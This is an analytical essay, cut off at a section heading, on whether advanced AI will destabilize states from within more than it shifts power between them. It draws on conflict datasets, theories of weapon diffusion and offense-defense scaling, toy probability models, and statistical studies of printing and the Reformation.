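# Will advanced AI destabilize states from within more than it shifts power between them?

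## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) can shift power both within countries and between them. One claim in the debate over AI and security is that the effect within countries will be larger. On this view, AI will mainly strengthen factions, insurgents, criminals and small states against governments and great powers, and will do less to change the balance among the great powers. Great powers here are the few states that can project military and economic strength worldwide, chiefly the United States and China.

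Most strategic writing on AI is about the United States and China. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe research on AI and war as almost entirely about conflict between great powers. They have some interest in saying so, because their paper argues for more attention to every other kind of war, but examples are easy to find. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how human-level AI would affect competition between the United States and China. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert papers on a race led by the same two countries.

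Most present-day conflicts are fought within states. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026), the standard source for such counts, reports 65 conflicts in 2025 with a government on at least one side, the most since its series began in 1946. Only eight were between states. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) describes the other 57 as fights between governments and rebel groups within a country. A government that expects to lose a province to a militia buys different things and watches different people than one that expects a contest with a rival power.

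### Two distinctions, four cases

The claim conflates two distinctions. The first is whether the effect falls within states or between them. The second is who benefits. A levelling technology narrows the gap between weak and strong actors, while a concentrating one widens it. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Levelling: the weak gain | Concentrating: the strong gain |
|---|---|---|
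| **Within a state** | An insurgency or criminal group gains (Mexican cartels with cheap drones) | A ruler, or a plotter close to the top, gains (a president who no longer depends on citizens as soldiers and taxpayers) |
| **Between states** | A small state gains (Ukraine's small drones against Russia) | A great power gains (the American lead in AI computing power) |

The cartel example shows how fast a cheap weapon can spread, though so far it has little to do with AI. Kempkey and colleagues cite 5 cartel drone attacks in Mexico in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and 260 in the first six months of 2023. They add that the skill passed between conflict zones so far has been human.

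*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states have always needed their people for labour, taxes and military service, and that this need gives the people influence over the state. If AI does the work, that influence weakens, which could strengthen the ruler. A ruler and an officer planning a coup against him both need subordinates who will obey, so AI that replaces subordinates could help either of them. Destabilization from within means a rise in the chance that a government loses control of territory, loses office by force, or can no longer enforce its laws, because of the acts of people inside the country. A successful coup fits that definition, but a ruler whom nobody can remove is evidence against the claim, even if the people under him are worse off.

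Ukraine is the usual example of a small state that makes up for its size with cheap machines. *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, describes AI as a cheap alternative to guided munitions, which only superpowers used to have. But it also says that artillery was still far deadlier than drones in Ukraine at the time, and it sees little chance of smaller powers "leapfrogging" to greater influence. Computing power is also concentrated in the two superpowers. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, at about 75 percent in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Segal adds that middle powers may never catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

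As people usually put it, the claim is both that AI changes more inside states than between them and that AI helps the weak more than the strong. Either could be true without the other. A shift of power between states means a lasting change in what one state can make another do, so a small state's gain over a great power counts as one. If AI helped small countries fend off large neighbours but had no effect on insurgencies, the weak would gain, but almost all of the change would be between states. If AI mainly helped palace guards carry out coups, the change would be internal, but the winners would be people who already had weapons and official positions.

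### What counts as destabilization

Governments can weaken long before anyone shoots at them. Political economists call the thing that weakens state capacity, a government's ability to tax, police, administer and enforce its decisions across its territory. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) writes effective statehood as a function of four parts,

$$S = \mathcal{S}(C, F, A, L),$$

where C is central control of force, F the ability to raise revenue, A administrative competence and L the credibility of the law. Each part raises S, and the paper assumes that the parts complement one another: an improvement in one is worth more where the others are strong. Read in the other direction, the assumption means that damage to one part drags down the value of the rest. If hackers shut a tax office for long enough, the police go unpaid. This is a modelling assumption and nobody has measured its strength,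 but it explains why an attacker need not defeat an army to cripple a state.

The conflict data miss most of this. UCDP treats whoever controls the capital as the government, even a party that controls "very little else".

Three kinds of event are partly internal and partly external. The simplest way to handle them is to count outcomes instead of events, so that an event that both destabilizes a state from within and shifts power between states counts in both categories.

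In a foreign influence campaign, an intelligence service might flood another country with AI-written posts. Because the sponsor is foreign, the campaign alone is not destabilization from within. If the target government changes its policy to suit the sponsor, power has shifted between states. If residents act on what they read and storm the parliament, or stop obeying the law in large numbers, that part is internal destabilization. A campaign that has neither effect is not counted under either category, however many people saw it.

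Militias backed by a great power are a more common problem, and Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) notes that states have backed armed groups in other countries more often over the past decade. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) classifies a civil war as "intrastate" if foreign states send only weapons, and as "internationalized intrastate", which is still a war between a government and rebels, if they send soldiers. By the same approach, territory that the militia takes counts here as an internal loss, because the fighters are inside the country, and any lasting leverage that the patron gains over the government counts separately as a shift between states. One odd result of the rule about capitals is that a rebel movement's conflicts can count as interstate once it takes the capital. The fight between the United States and Britain on one side and Yemen's Houthis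 on the other is listed among the eight interstate conflicts of 2025, because the Houthis, who began as insurgents, hold Sanaa.

A coup can also change a country's alliances. Soldiers took power in Niger in 2023, and within a year the country's old alliances had collapsed and Russia had an embassy in the capital, according to New Lines' *Why Niger Left the West and Embraced Russia*. In August 2026 other soldiers mutinied against the junta and took hostages at a base in the capital. Asadu (2026), in *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector*, reports that the presidential guard put down the mutiny with the help of Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary force, and that analysts thought either side could have won until the Russians stepped in. Madagascar looks similar. Russian mercenaries have guarded its new leader since the coup of October 2025, according to Afrique XXI's *Back to the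 Future in Madagascar*. If AI had helped the plotters in such a coup, the case would count both as internal destabilization, because of the seizure of power, and as a shift of power between states, because of the realignment.

This last case complicates the comparison because instability within states can also shift power between them. The two therefore rise together to some degree, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

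### More by what measure?

"More" needs a yardstick, and the four obvious ones disagree.

By number of conflicts, internal wars lead by 57 to 8. UCDP's threshold is 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, in a dispute over government or territory. The Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research uses a much broader definition that takes in disputes without violence, and HIIK (2026) counts 241 internal conflicts against 60 between states, a ratio of four to one where Uppsala's is seven to one. Recent growth looks quite different. Conflicts between states went from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025. For 2024, Rustad (2025), in *Conflict Trends*, gave a total of 61, which leaves 57 internal ones, the same number as a year later. On those figures the entire rise came from wars between states. (The truth is probably a little less stark. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict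 Trends*, writes that 65 is six more than any earlier year, which implies that Uppsala has since revised the 2024 total to 59 or lower, and in that case internal conflicts rose too.)

Death counts can support either side, depending on which deaths are included. Russia's war with Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 percent of all battle-related deaths and more than all internal wars combined. But Uppsala counts the deliberate killing of civilians separately, as one-sided violence, and that killed 76,500 people, most of them in Sudan. Fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels killed another 14,500. Including both categories brings the total to 244,600 and lowers the Russia–Ukraine war's share to 39 percent. The full total is better for this question because the worst of the killing in Sudan followed the fall of El Fasher to a paramilitary force, which is the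 kind of loss of territory that the claim is about.

The internal side looks strongest when the measure is the number of governments overthrown, partly because of how coups are defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, along with 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security, names nine African countries where soldiers have taken power in the recent wave. Many coups kill too few people to count as armed conflicts, so the conflict counts understate this kind of instability. But Powell and Thyne, who maintain another widely used list, define a coup as an attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the executive, and call it a success if the plotters hold power for seven days. That definition excludes foreign invasions,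 so a fair count would have to add the governments that foreign armies have overthrown.

That leaves expected harm from rare disasters, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If, for illustration, a great-power war that kills 100 million people had a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, even though nearly every year would see none. If AI doubled that chance, the increase alone would exceed the toll from all one-sided killing in 2025. The same calculation applies to a terrorist group with an engineered pathogen, and including that harm could shift the answer back toward internal destabilization. Kempkey and colleagues split it into the rate of attempts, their success rate and their severity. Both estimates depend on probabilities that nobody has observed.

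All of these figures describe levels, and the claim is about change. Fifty-seven internal wars are no support for it unless AI added to them. Write W for instability within states and B for shifts between them. The comparison is then

$$W_{\text{with AI}} - W_{\text{without AI}} \quad \text{against} \quad B_{\text{with AI}} - B_{\text{without AI}},$$

and the world without AI is not available for inspection. When Bartlett asked whether American policy had caused the recent rise in wars, Therése Pettersson of UCDP replied that the data could not establish a direct causal link. They can establish one for AI no better. Even with perfect knowledge a choice would remain between absolute and proportional change. A 5 percent rise in internal conflicts is about three more wars, and a 25 percent rise in interstate ones is two more, so the same facts would support either answer.

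A worse difficulty is that B may not show up in any of the four yardsticks. If AI gave China or the United States a decisive economic or military lead, other countries might comply without a war, a coup or any deaths. A tally of violence would then show only AI destabilizing states from within and miss the larger event, so shifts between states need their own indicators.

### What AI systems can do, and who can get them

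The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text. They write, translate, answer technical questions and produce software. When set up as "agents", they can also operate a computer through long chains of steps with little supervision. One common measure of their ability is the length of task they can complete. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. Newer models have since overtaken it. Militias could use such systems to make up for a shortage of programmers, and governments could use them to make up for a shortage of censors.

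Whether both can have it depends on how the maker releases the model. A closed model stays on the company's servers, so the company can refuse requests, keep records or cut off a customer. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) explains that anyone can download an open-weight model's trained weights (the numbers that make up the model) and run them. A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code. Once the weights are released, the maker cannot recall them or watch what people do with them.

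Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November). It also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and six to seven months for cyber skills. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, where developers cannot tune a model to the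 questions.

A head start of three months, or even ten, is short by the standards of military technology, which supports the levelling side of the argument. But these figures probably understate how far behind weaker groups are. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which a friendly government might get to use but a rebel group would not. The largest open models also need a server full of specialised chips and someone who can keep it running.

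## Theories of who gains from a new technology

Most theories relevant to this question are older than language models. They start from different properties of a technology: what it costs to make, who controls access to it, how much an organisation must change to use it, and how fast the other side can respond. AI is hard to acquire or use by some of these measures and easy by others, which largely explains why the theories lead to different conclusions about it.

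### Expensive weapons and cheap ones

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), George Orwell complained that newspapers had hardly asked how difficult the bomb was to manufacture, which he thought would decide who held power. He argued that societies tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is costly or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

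Orwell argued that a weapon that needs heavy industry belongs to whoever controls the industry. People could make muskets almost anywhere, and he credited them with the success of the American and French revolutions. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and smugglers could carry it, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. He thought every later advance in weapons had favoured the state. He counted five countries able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945. He thought the atomic bomb was about as hard to produce as a battleship, and he expected it to leave two or three super-states that could not conquer one another and that their own subjects could not overthrow.

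Orwell thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle would have wiped out the distinction between great and small states and also weakened the state's hold on the individual. Because he did not separate power within states from power between them, his rule might help us judge whether AI is a levelling technology, but not whether the larger change would come inside countries or between them.

AI fits both of Orwell's lists. Training a leading model takes a large data centre and a budget that few companies have, but using the finished model costs little. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that an extra copy of a piece of software often costs very little and that the cost tends to fall along with the price of computing. Open-weight models are nearer to the rifle, because the developer has already paid for the training and the model, unlike a battleship,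 can be copied. Models that a company keeps to itself are nearer to the battleship, so if the most dangerous abilities exist only in those, Orwell's rule predicts that power will concentrate.

Orwell also attached a condition that people tend to omit when they repeat his rule. A simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". Governments can buy cheap weapons too, and in larger numbers. They can also answer a cheap AI model with a more expensive one, for instance by using a better model to search for the attacker's accounts. Orwell admitted that his rule had exceptions, but he did not discuss how long an answer takes to arrive, which for AI may matter more than the price.

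### Open and closed invention

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a security scholar, gives more weight to access than to cost in *Power to the People* (2019). In what she calls a closed revolution, political or scientific elites restrict a new technology, as they did with radar and nuclear weapons. In an open one, anybody can buy the technology, pass it on and invent new uses for it. Sellers want as many customers as possible, governments hesitate to restrict a product that industry likes, and some customers want to hurt people. Her main historical cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. She places drones, 3D printing and AI in the open category and expects terrorists to use them to expand their methods.

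*Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) contains reviews of Cronin's book and her reply. Deborah Avant objected that the book treats state power as what keeps violence in check and neglects what the same technologies do for badly behaved states. Her examples include targeted killing by drone and leaders who spread falsehoods on social media. Cronin answered that she had set out to explain how non-state groups innovate, and that the book does describe abuses by states. This is a reasonable defence, but it still leaves out how much states gain by comparison. An open technology could arm terrorists and arm the police even more.

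Avant also asked why Cronin had chosen those two weapons. Cronin said she wanted to understand two inventions with an outsized effect on political violence, and that she had also looked at explosives that failed to catch on. Her choice is useful for learning how a weapon spreads, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often open technologies are destabilizing, because she picked the most destabilizing ones.

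Jennifer Spindel's objection applies more directly to AI. Alfred Nobel could not know who was using his dynamite, whereas drones from the Chinese company DJI sent their location back to the manufacturer at every launch. Developers can likewise track who uses a closed AI model, but not who uses an open-weight one. Spindel also notes that Cronin thought armed groups unlikely to get hold of "full artificial intelligence". Events have gone against that forecast on access, since open-weight models are now only months behind the best public ones. It is harder to dismiss Spindel's own conclusion that such groups will have enough skill to use new tools, but less than the states and companies that build them.

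A technology can also change category. The Kalashnikov began as a Soviet military secret and later spread around the world. Governments could close off the strongest AI models, or a company could release weights it had meant to keep private, and either would change Cronin's prediction.

### Who can take up a new method

A suicide bomb costs about $150 in parts, yet only 41 of 233 terrorist groups in one study ever used the method, so price and access cannot fully explain who adopts it. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) explains the gap with adoption-capacity theory. According to the theory, new military methods differ in their financial intensity, which is the amount of money and other resources they take, and in how much organizational capital they require, which is roughly an organization's ability to change its doctrine, training and routines. Suicide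 bombing needs little money but a great deal of organizational change, because a group has to recruit and train differently and accept the loss of members.

Michael Horowitz applies the same scheme to states. As the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* summarises it, aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, while nuclear weapons require a lot of money but little reorganisation. Expensive innovations tend to reinforce the existing balance of power, and cheap ones threaten it. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation give the first users a longer lead.

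The surprising part is that heavy organizational demands can favour newcomers. Established organisations have experts whose standing depends on the old method, and committees that can block a new one. Studies of disk-drive makers had found that leading firms coped well with improvements to existing products and badly with products that required a different way of working. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's book, gives a naval version. The battleship *Dreadnought* made a gap between new and old fleets, and Germany, which had less of an old fleet to abandon, eventually gained on Britain. (Germany was a newcomer to naval power but hardly a weak state, so the example is a shift between great powers.)

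The theory's prediction for AI depends on how much an organisation must change to use it well. If using AI well costs little money but requires rebuilding how an organisation works, a young militia or a newly founded police unit might manage it sooner than an old interior ministry. If it takes little more than typing a request in plain language, the ministry can adopt AI just as fast.

#### The suicide-terrorism test

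Horowitz tested the idea by asking whether older terrorist groups were less likely to use suicide attacks. He started with 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006 and kept the 233 that had made more than one attack and killed at least one person. In his simplest statistical model, each additional year of age cuts the odds of using suicide attacks by about 6 percent.

The link between a group's age and its adoption of suicide bombing came almost entirely from religious groups. A religious group's estimated chance of adoption was between 50 and 60 percent in its first five years, 27 percent by year fifteen and 15 percent by year twenty-two. For other groups it never exceeded 7.5 percent, and age made no significant difference. Horowitz argues that the know-how spread through religious networks. Before the embassy bombings of 1998, for example, Osama bin Laden sent al-Qaeda members to learn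 from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia group, despite their theological differences. Older organisations such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted suicide bombing, although they had plenty of experience with explosives.

Gilli and Gilli re-examined this case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support the theory once the research design is corrected. Horowitz disputed that, and they restated their three objections in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

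The most damaging criticism is that Horowitz measured a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, even if the group had long since disappeared. A group that existed only in 1983 counts as 23 years old, and one that existed only in 2005 counts as one. The variable therefore measures how recently a group began and gives little indication of how bureaucratic it had become. Of the 41 groups that used suicide attacks, 18 were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some of them may have intended to use suicide attacks from the start.

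Andrea and Mauro Gilli also argued that the business research behind the theory is at least as much about size as about age. When they tested size, it either had no effect or made groups more likely to adopt suicide attacks. Horowitz had assumed that every group wanted to use suicide attacks, which treats any group that didn't use them as unable to. When the Gillis added a rough measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, the theory's key variable was not statistically significant at the usual level in seven of nine models. Their explanation is that groups turn to suicide attacks when a strong army makes ordinary attacks hard. About 77 percent of the attacks they examined hit security or political targets, which are usually well guarded.

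Horowitz reasonably replied that a count of armoured vehicles is an odd measure of how well a country guards its police stations, and that the Gillis' data on them stop in 2001, before the decade in which suicide bombing was most prominent. He also said that the theory's core prediction concerned whether a group was founded before or after the method first appeared in the early 1980s. But this does not fix the test, because a group that dissolved in 1987 had seen few suicide campaigns to copy, however flexible it was.

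So the terrorism case is weak evidence that young, flexible groups will be first to exploit AI. Organization may still matter elsewhere, and the Gillis themselves found that it limits the spread of drone warfare. If they are right about motive, an army that uses AI to block ordinary insurgent tactics gives insurgents a stronger reason to try new ones. The Yale reviewer also complains that the theory defines organizational capital so vaguely that it is easy to infer it from success and then use it to explain that success.

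### Institutions and stakes

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, studies how armed groups use the weapons they already have. His book *Nonstate Warfare* (2021) places methods of fighting on a scale from "Fabian" to "Napoleonic", terms whose definitions Maher quotes in *Land Power Library*. A purely Fabian force never makes a stand to defend ground, hides among civilians and prefers light arms. A purely Napoleonic force masses uniformed troops and heavy weapons to take and hold ground. Nearly all real forces, including those of states, fall somewhere between.

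Biddle argues that a group's position on the scale depends mainly on its institutions and on what its leaders think they stand to lose, and less on its equipment. Holding ground under modern fire takes interdependent specialists who trust one another to do their share of the dangerous work. A band that plants roadside bombs needs much less specialization and trust. Biddle holds that groups can fight in the most demanding way only if they have mature institutions and face a threat to their existence, and even then they may not. Institutions can take a century or more to adapt, so he treats them as fixed over the decades that concern him.

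Biddle's best-known case is Hezbollah's war with Israel in 2006. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Guerillas, Warlords, and Militias Fight More Like State Armies, Warns Stephen Biddle* describes a militia that defended southern Lebanon much as a regular army would and inflicted unexpectedly heavy casualties. Hezbollah had an elected council that chose its secretary-general, and offices whose authority did not depend on who held them. It also thought it was fighting for its survival. The book draws partly on 137 interviews with participants in campaigns in five countries.

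On this theory, two militias with the same AI model would get very different results from it. A militia with a working chain of command could use it to plan supply routes and train drone crews, while the captains in a loose alliance of warlords might not even share their maps. The gains would go to a few groups that already look rather like states. They are also the most able to seize and hold territory, which this report counts as a form of destabilization.

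Hezbollah also had modern precision-guided antitank weapons, and without them the same institutions might have achieved far less. This fits Biddle's theory, because he expects groups with suitable internal politics to exploit modern weapons. A serious limit of the theory is that it explains how groups fight, not whether they win. The teaching notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonstate Warfare* also make this distinction.

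AI might also supply some of what weak institutions lack. A model can keep accounts, draft orders and flag ammunition shortages. If that is enough to turn a gang into something like an army, then institutions, the slowest variable to change in Biddle's account, could change in a few years. His cases provide no evidence either way. But much of the problem he describes is getting people to risk their lives for one another, and better administration does little to solve that.

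### When both sides get stronger

These theories leave out the government's response. The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe show that this balance can change simply because both sides invest more, although people often treat it as a fixed property of an era.

Their clearest example is software. Suppose a program contains N flaws that nobody has found. An attacker finds A of them at random and a defender finds and fixes D. The expected number that the attacker can still exploit is

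$$E = \min(N,A)\times\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}.$$

When an attacker and a defender increase their effort equally, the increase can benefit the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. For example, if a piece of software has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the defender has probably found a different one. That figure rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion behaves the same way, because small armies leave gaps along a front where an attacker can concentrate, and large ones eventually fill the gaps.

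The turn towards defence happens only if a defender who fully covers a point is safe there and can cover every point that matters. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. If each interceptor stops its target 80 percent of the time, and missiles and interceptors both increase from 10 to 100, the number of missiles getting through rises from 2 to 20. For swarms of drones, which can hover and coordinate, the two researchers think a defensive turn is plausible but far from certain.

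They leave terrorism for future work. A government facing insurgents has to protect police posts, pipelines, markets and officials' cars, and covering all of these looks much harder than fixing all the flaws in one program. If so, AI would favour attackers for longer in an insurgency than in computer networks. Even in software, the result depends on the assumption that programmers introduce no new flaws during the contest. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender by leaving fewer for the attacker to use.

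Some writers doubt that technology does much to determine whether attackers or defenders gain. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no technology inherently favors attack or defense and that peace depends on statecraft, though it makes a partial exception for AI and especially for biotechnology. Tabarrok argues that the balance rarely changes, citing the lack of a long-run trend in deaths from conflict. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths do not measure the balance. This seems right, because a government might give in before anybody died if attack became easy, and Garfinkel and Dafoe decline to assume that easier attack means more war.

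### A worked contest

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no real conflict. Let R be the strength of a challenger and S the strength of the state, and let the challenger's chance of winning be

$$P=\frac{R}{R+S}.$$

Start with a challenger of strength 5 and a state of strength 100.

| Who has AI | Challenger | State | Challenger's chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
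| Both, and it triples their strength | 15 | 300 | 4.8% |
| Only the challenger | 15 | 100 | 13% |
| Only the state | 5 | 300 | 1.6% |

If AI made both sides a hundred times stronger on the same day, the state's chance of losing a contest would still be 4.8 percent. The chance stays at 13 percent only until the state catches up, so the adoption lag, the time between one side's effective use of a technology and the other's, matters most. With one such contest a year, the chance that the state loses at least once in ten years is 39 percent if there is no lag and 49 percent if the state takes two years to catch up. If the state adopts first, the challenger's chance of winning falls until it catches up.

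Raw strength does matter during the lag. A tenfold gain for the challenger alone would raise its chance to 33 percent. When both sides adopt together, strength cancels out only because this formula depends on the ratio between them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model drops that assumption, and where they are right about scaling, AI's strength has an effect even then.

The relevant lag is longer than the few months between the best closed models and the open ones. Getting a model may take less time than putting it to use. A police force also has to find the money, rewrite its procedures and persuade its officers, while a gang has to find someone competent who will not inform on it. Horowitz's theory mainly addresses this part of the lag, so it is unfortunate that his terrorism test failed.

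AI could also produce more challengers without making any of them stronger. If each has a 1 percent chance of success and they act independently, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n.$$

If each challenger has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2 percent with two challengers and 9.6 percent with ten. For two challengers to pose the same risk as ten, AI would have to raise each one's chance from 1 percent to about 4.9 percent. A state can undo a gain in challengers' strength by catching up technically, but that would not remove the eight extra challengers.

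Assuming that the groups' chances are independent could overstate or understate the risk to the government. Armed groups often fight each other, which helps the government, but they can also force it to spread its forces thin. If ten groups of strength 1 force a state of strength 100 to divide itself evenly, each faces an opponent of strength 10, and the chance that at least one wins rises to 61 percent. If Biddle is right, most new groups will lack the institutions to hold what they take, which is a reason for caution about counting every one as a serious entrant.

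This second channel is one of the better theoretical reasons to expect more change inside states than between them. When violence becomes easier, new gangs and militias can form within months, but new countries very rarely do. Between states, AI has to work mostly through the strength of existing countries and how quickly they adopt it.

### Weak states and strong ones

The theories described so far mostly treat "the state" as one kind of opponent. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (Spring 2026) predicts opposite outcomes for different states. Cheap AI-guided drones let small groups hit power stations, water plants and airfields far from where they operate. In fragile countries, governments that cannot prevent these attacks can no longer claim to provide safety, and the state comes to exist in name only across large areas. Control passes to warlords or to companies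 backed by a major power, much like the Hudson's Bay Company, which once governed parts of North America.

Stronger states respond to the same threat by tightening control. According to the essay, Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia would probably be capable of this. States that adapt would replace much of their bureaucracy with AI, track everyone inside their borders and search private communications for signs of discontent. The historical parallel is the Catholic Church, which lost much of Europe in the Reformation and became more centralised in what remained.

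AI would level power in weak states and concentrate it in strong ones. A plausible reason is the lag before governments learn to counter a new weapon. A rich government with working ministries might do so in a year, while a poor one might never manage it. Rulers of strong states might also use automated forces against rivals within their own governments, or face coups by officers who control those forces.

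The essay offers thin evidence and calls its argument a thought experiment. It opens with two drone operations from June 2025, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers and Israel's on Iranian air defences. Both used small drones smuggled deep into enemy territory or launched from inside it, but governments at war carried out both. The attacks are good evidence that a state can hurt a larger one cheaply. An insurgent group would need comparable planning and intelligence as well as the drones, and by Biddle's account few could match them. The essay also says little about countries such as Brazil and India, where the central government is capable but armed groups have long resisted it in some districts.

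## Printing and mobile phones: statistical studies of communication and revolt

The Protestant Reformation provides economists with some of their most detailed data on a new communication technology during a revolt. Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. In 1517 Martin Luther published his attack on church practices. In 1521 the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation of principalities and cities centred on Germany, banned his works, but printers kept producing them. The Bohemian preacher Jan Hus had made similar complaints and been burned at the stake a century earlier, before Gutenberg's press.

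One failure and one success do not show that printing caused the different outcomes. Cities that adopted printing may have been richer, freer or better educated than others, and might have turned Protestant without it.

### Cities with and without a press

Rubin (2014) estimated in *Printing and Protestants* that a city with at least one press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. For example, if a city without a press had a 30 percent chance of converting, an otherwise identical city with one would have had at least a 59 percent chance.

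An earlier draft, Rubin (2012), describes how the economic historian Jared Rubin took the cities of Central and Western Europe that had a press or a recorded population by 1500 and noted which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. He also recorded factors that might have influenced both printing and religion: population, a university, a bishop, self-government, access to water, and the distance to Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli worked. All the cities in Spain and Italy stayed Catholic and all those in Scandinavia became Protestant, so they do not affect the final estimates. Most of the evidence comes from the Holy Roman Empire.

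Without controls, cities with presses were less likely to turn Protestant, partly because printers preferred large cities, which converted more slowly than smaller cities with similar self-government. With all of Rubin's controls, cities with a press were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600. There is no clear effect for 1530, which is odd because pamphlets ought to have mattered most at the start. Rubin suspected a hidden bias in where presses were located. The Church was one of the printers' best customers, so presses may have gone to places where the clergy were strong and reform was slow.

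To get round this, Rubin used an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that separates cause from correlation. Gutenberg's circle kept the recipe for casting metal type secret, and the early printers were mostly his apprentices and partners, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses first. The calculation has two stages:

$$\text{Press}_i=\alpha_1+\beta_1\,\text{Distance}_i+\gamma_1X_i+\varepsilon_i$$

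$$\Pr(\text{Protestant}_i)=\Phi\left(\alpha_2+\beta_2\,\widehat{\text{Press}}_i+\gamma_2X_i\right)$$

Here X stands for the other facts about city i, including its region, and Φ is a function that turns a score into a probability. The first line uses a city's distance to Mainz to predict whether it had a press. The second uses that prediction instead of whether the city actually had one, so a press that a city got because its bishop wanted it should no longer distort the estimate. The estimates rise to 52 points by 1530, 44 by 1560 and 29 by 1600. Rubin interprets this to mean that printing helped start the Reformation, while politics and Catholic efforts to reverse it had more influence on where it lasted.

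The estimate for 1600 has changed between drafts. Rubin (2011), a still earlier draft, gave 57 points, though for cities within ten miles of a press and only inside the Empire. According to a footnote in the 2012 draft, another standard way of fitting the model gives weaker results, including a negative estimate for 1600 that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 1560 estimate is more than four times as large with the instrument as without it, and a gap that large requires a great deal of hidden bias.

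Rubin's method also requires that distance from Mainz affected religion only through the press. Rubin checked that distance did not predict which cities had bishops, governed themselves or grew faster. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, doubts the method. By 1480 presses had reached more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries, so distance can hardly have kept a city from having one in 1500. Zhao argues that the correlation arises because neighbouring places resemble one another, which makes distance from almost anywhere look important. In simulations where an outcome depended entirely on distance from one random point, distance from a different random point was statistically significant 94 percent of the time. Zhao also reran an older regression on the spread of Protestantism, replacing Wittenberg with 25 other places, and distance from 24 of them also appeared to predict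 Protestantism. Nearness to Rome appeared to make a city more likely to turn Protestant, with over three times the effect of nearness to Wittenberg.

Those reruns concern Wittenberg, and the estimates based on Mainz may be more reliable. But the simulations apply to any instrument of this type. Presses plausibly helped the reformers, who wrote short pamphlets to be read aloud to people who could not read. The 29-point estimate is much less certain, too uncertain to use in a forecast about AI.

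Even with a valid instrument, a comparison between cities measures only how much a press changed one city's chances relative to another's. It can't be added up to give the effect on Europe as a whole, because if every town had owned a press in 1500, the bishops would have had more presses too. AI reaches rebels and governments in most countries within months of each other, so the effect that matters is the total one, which this method doesn't measure.

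#### Why some towns got presses, and what printers did with them

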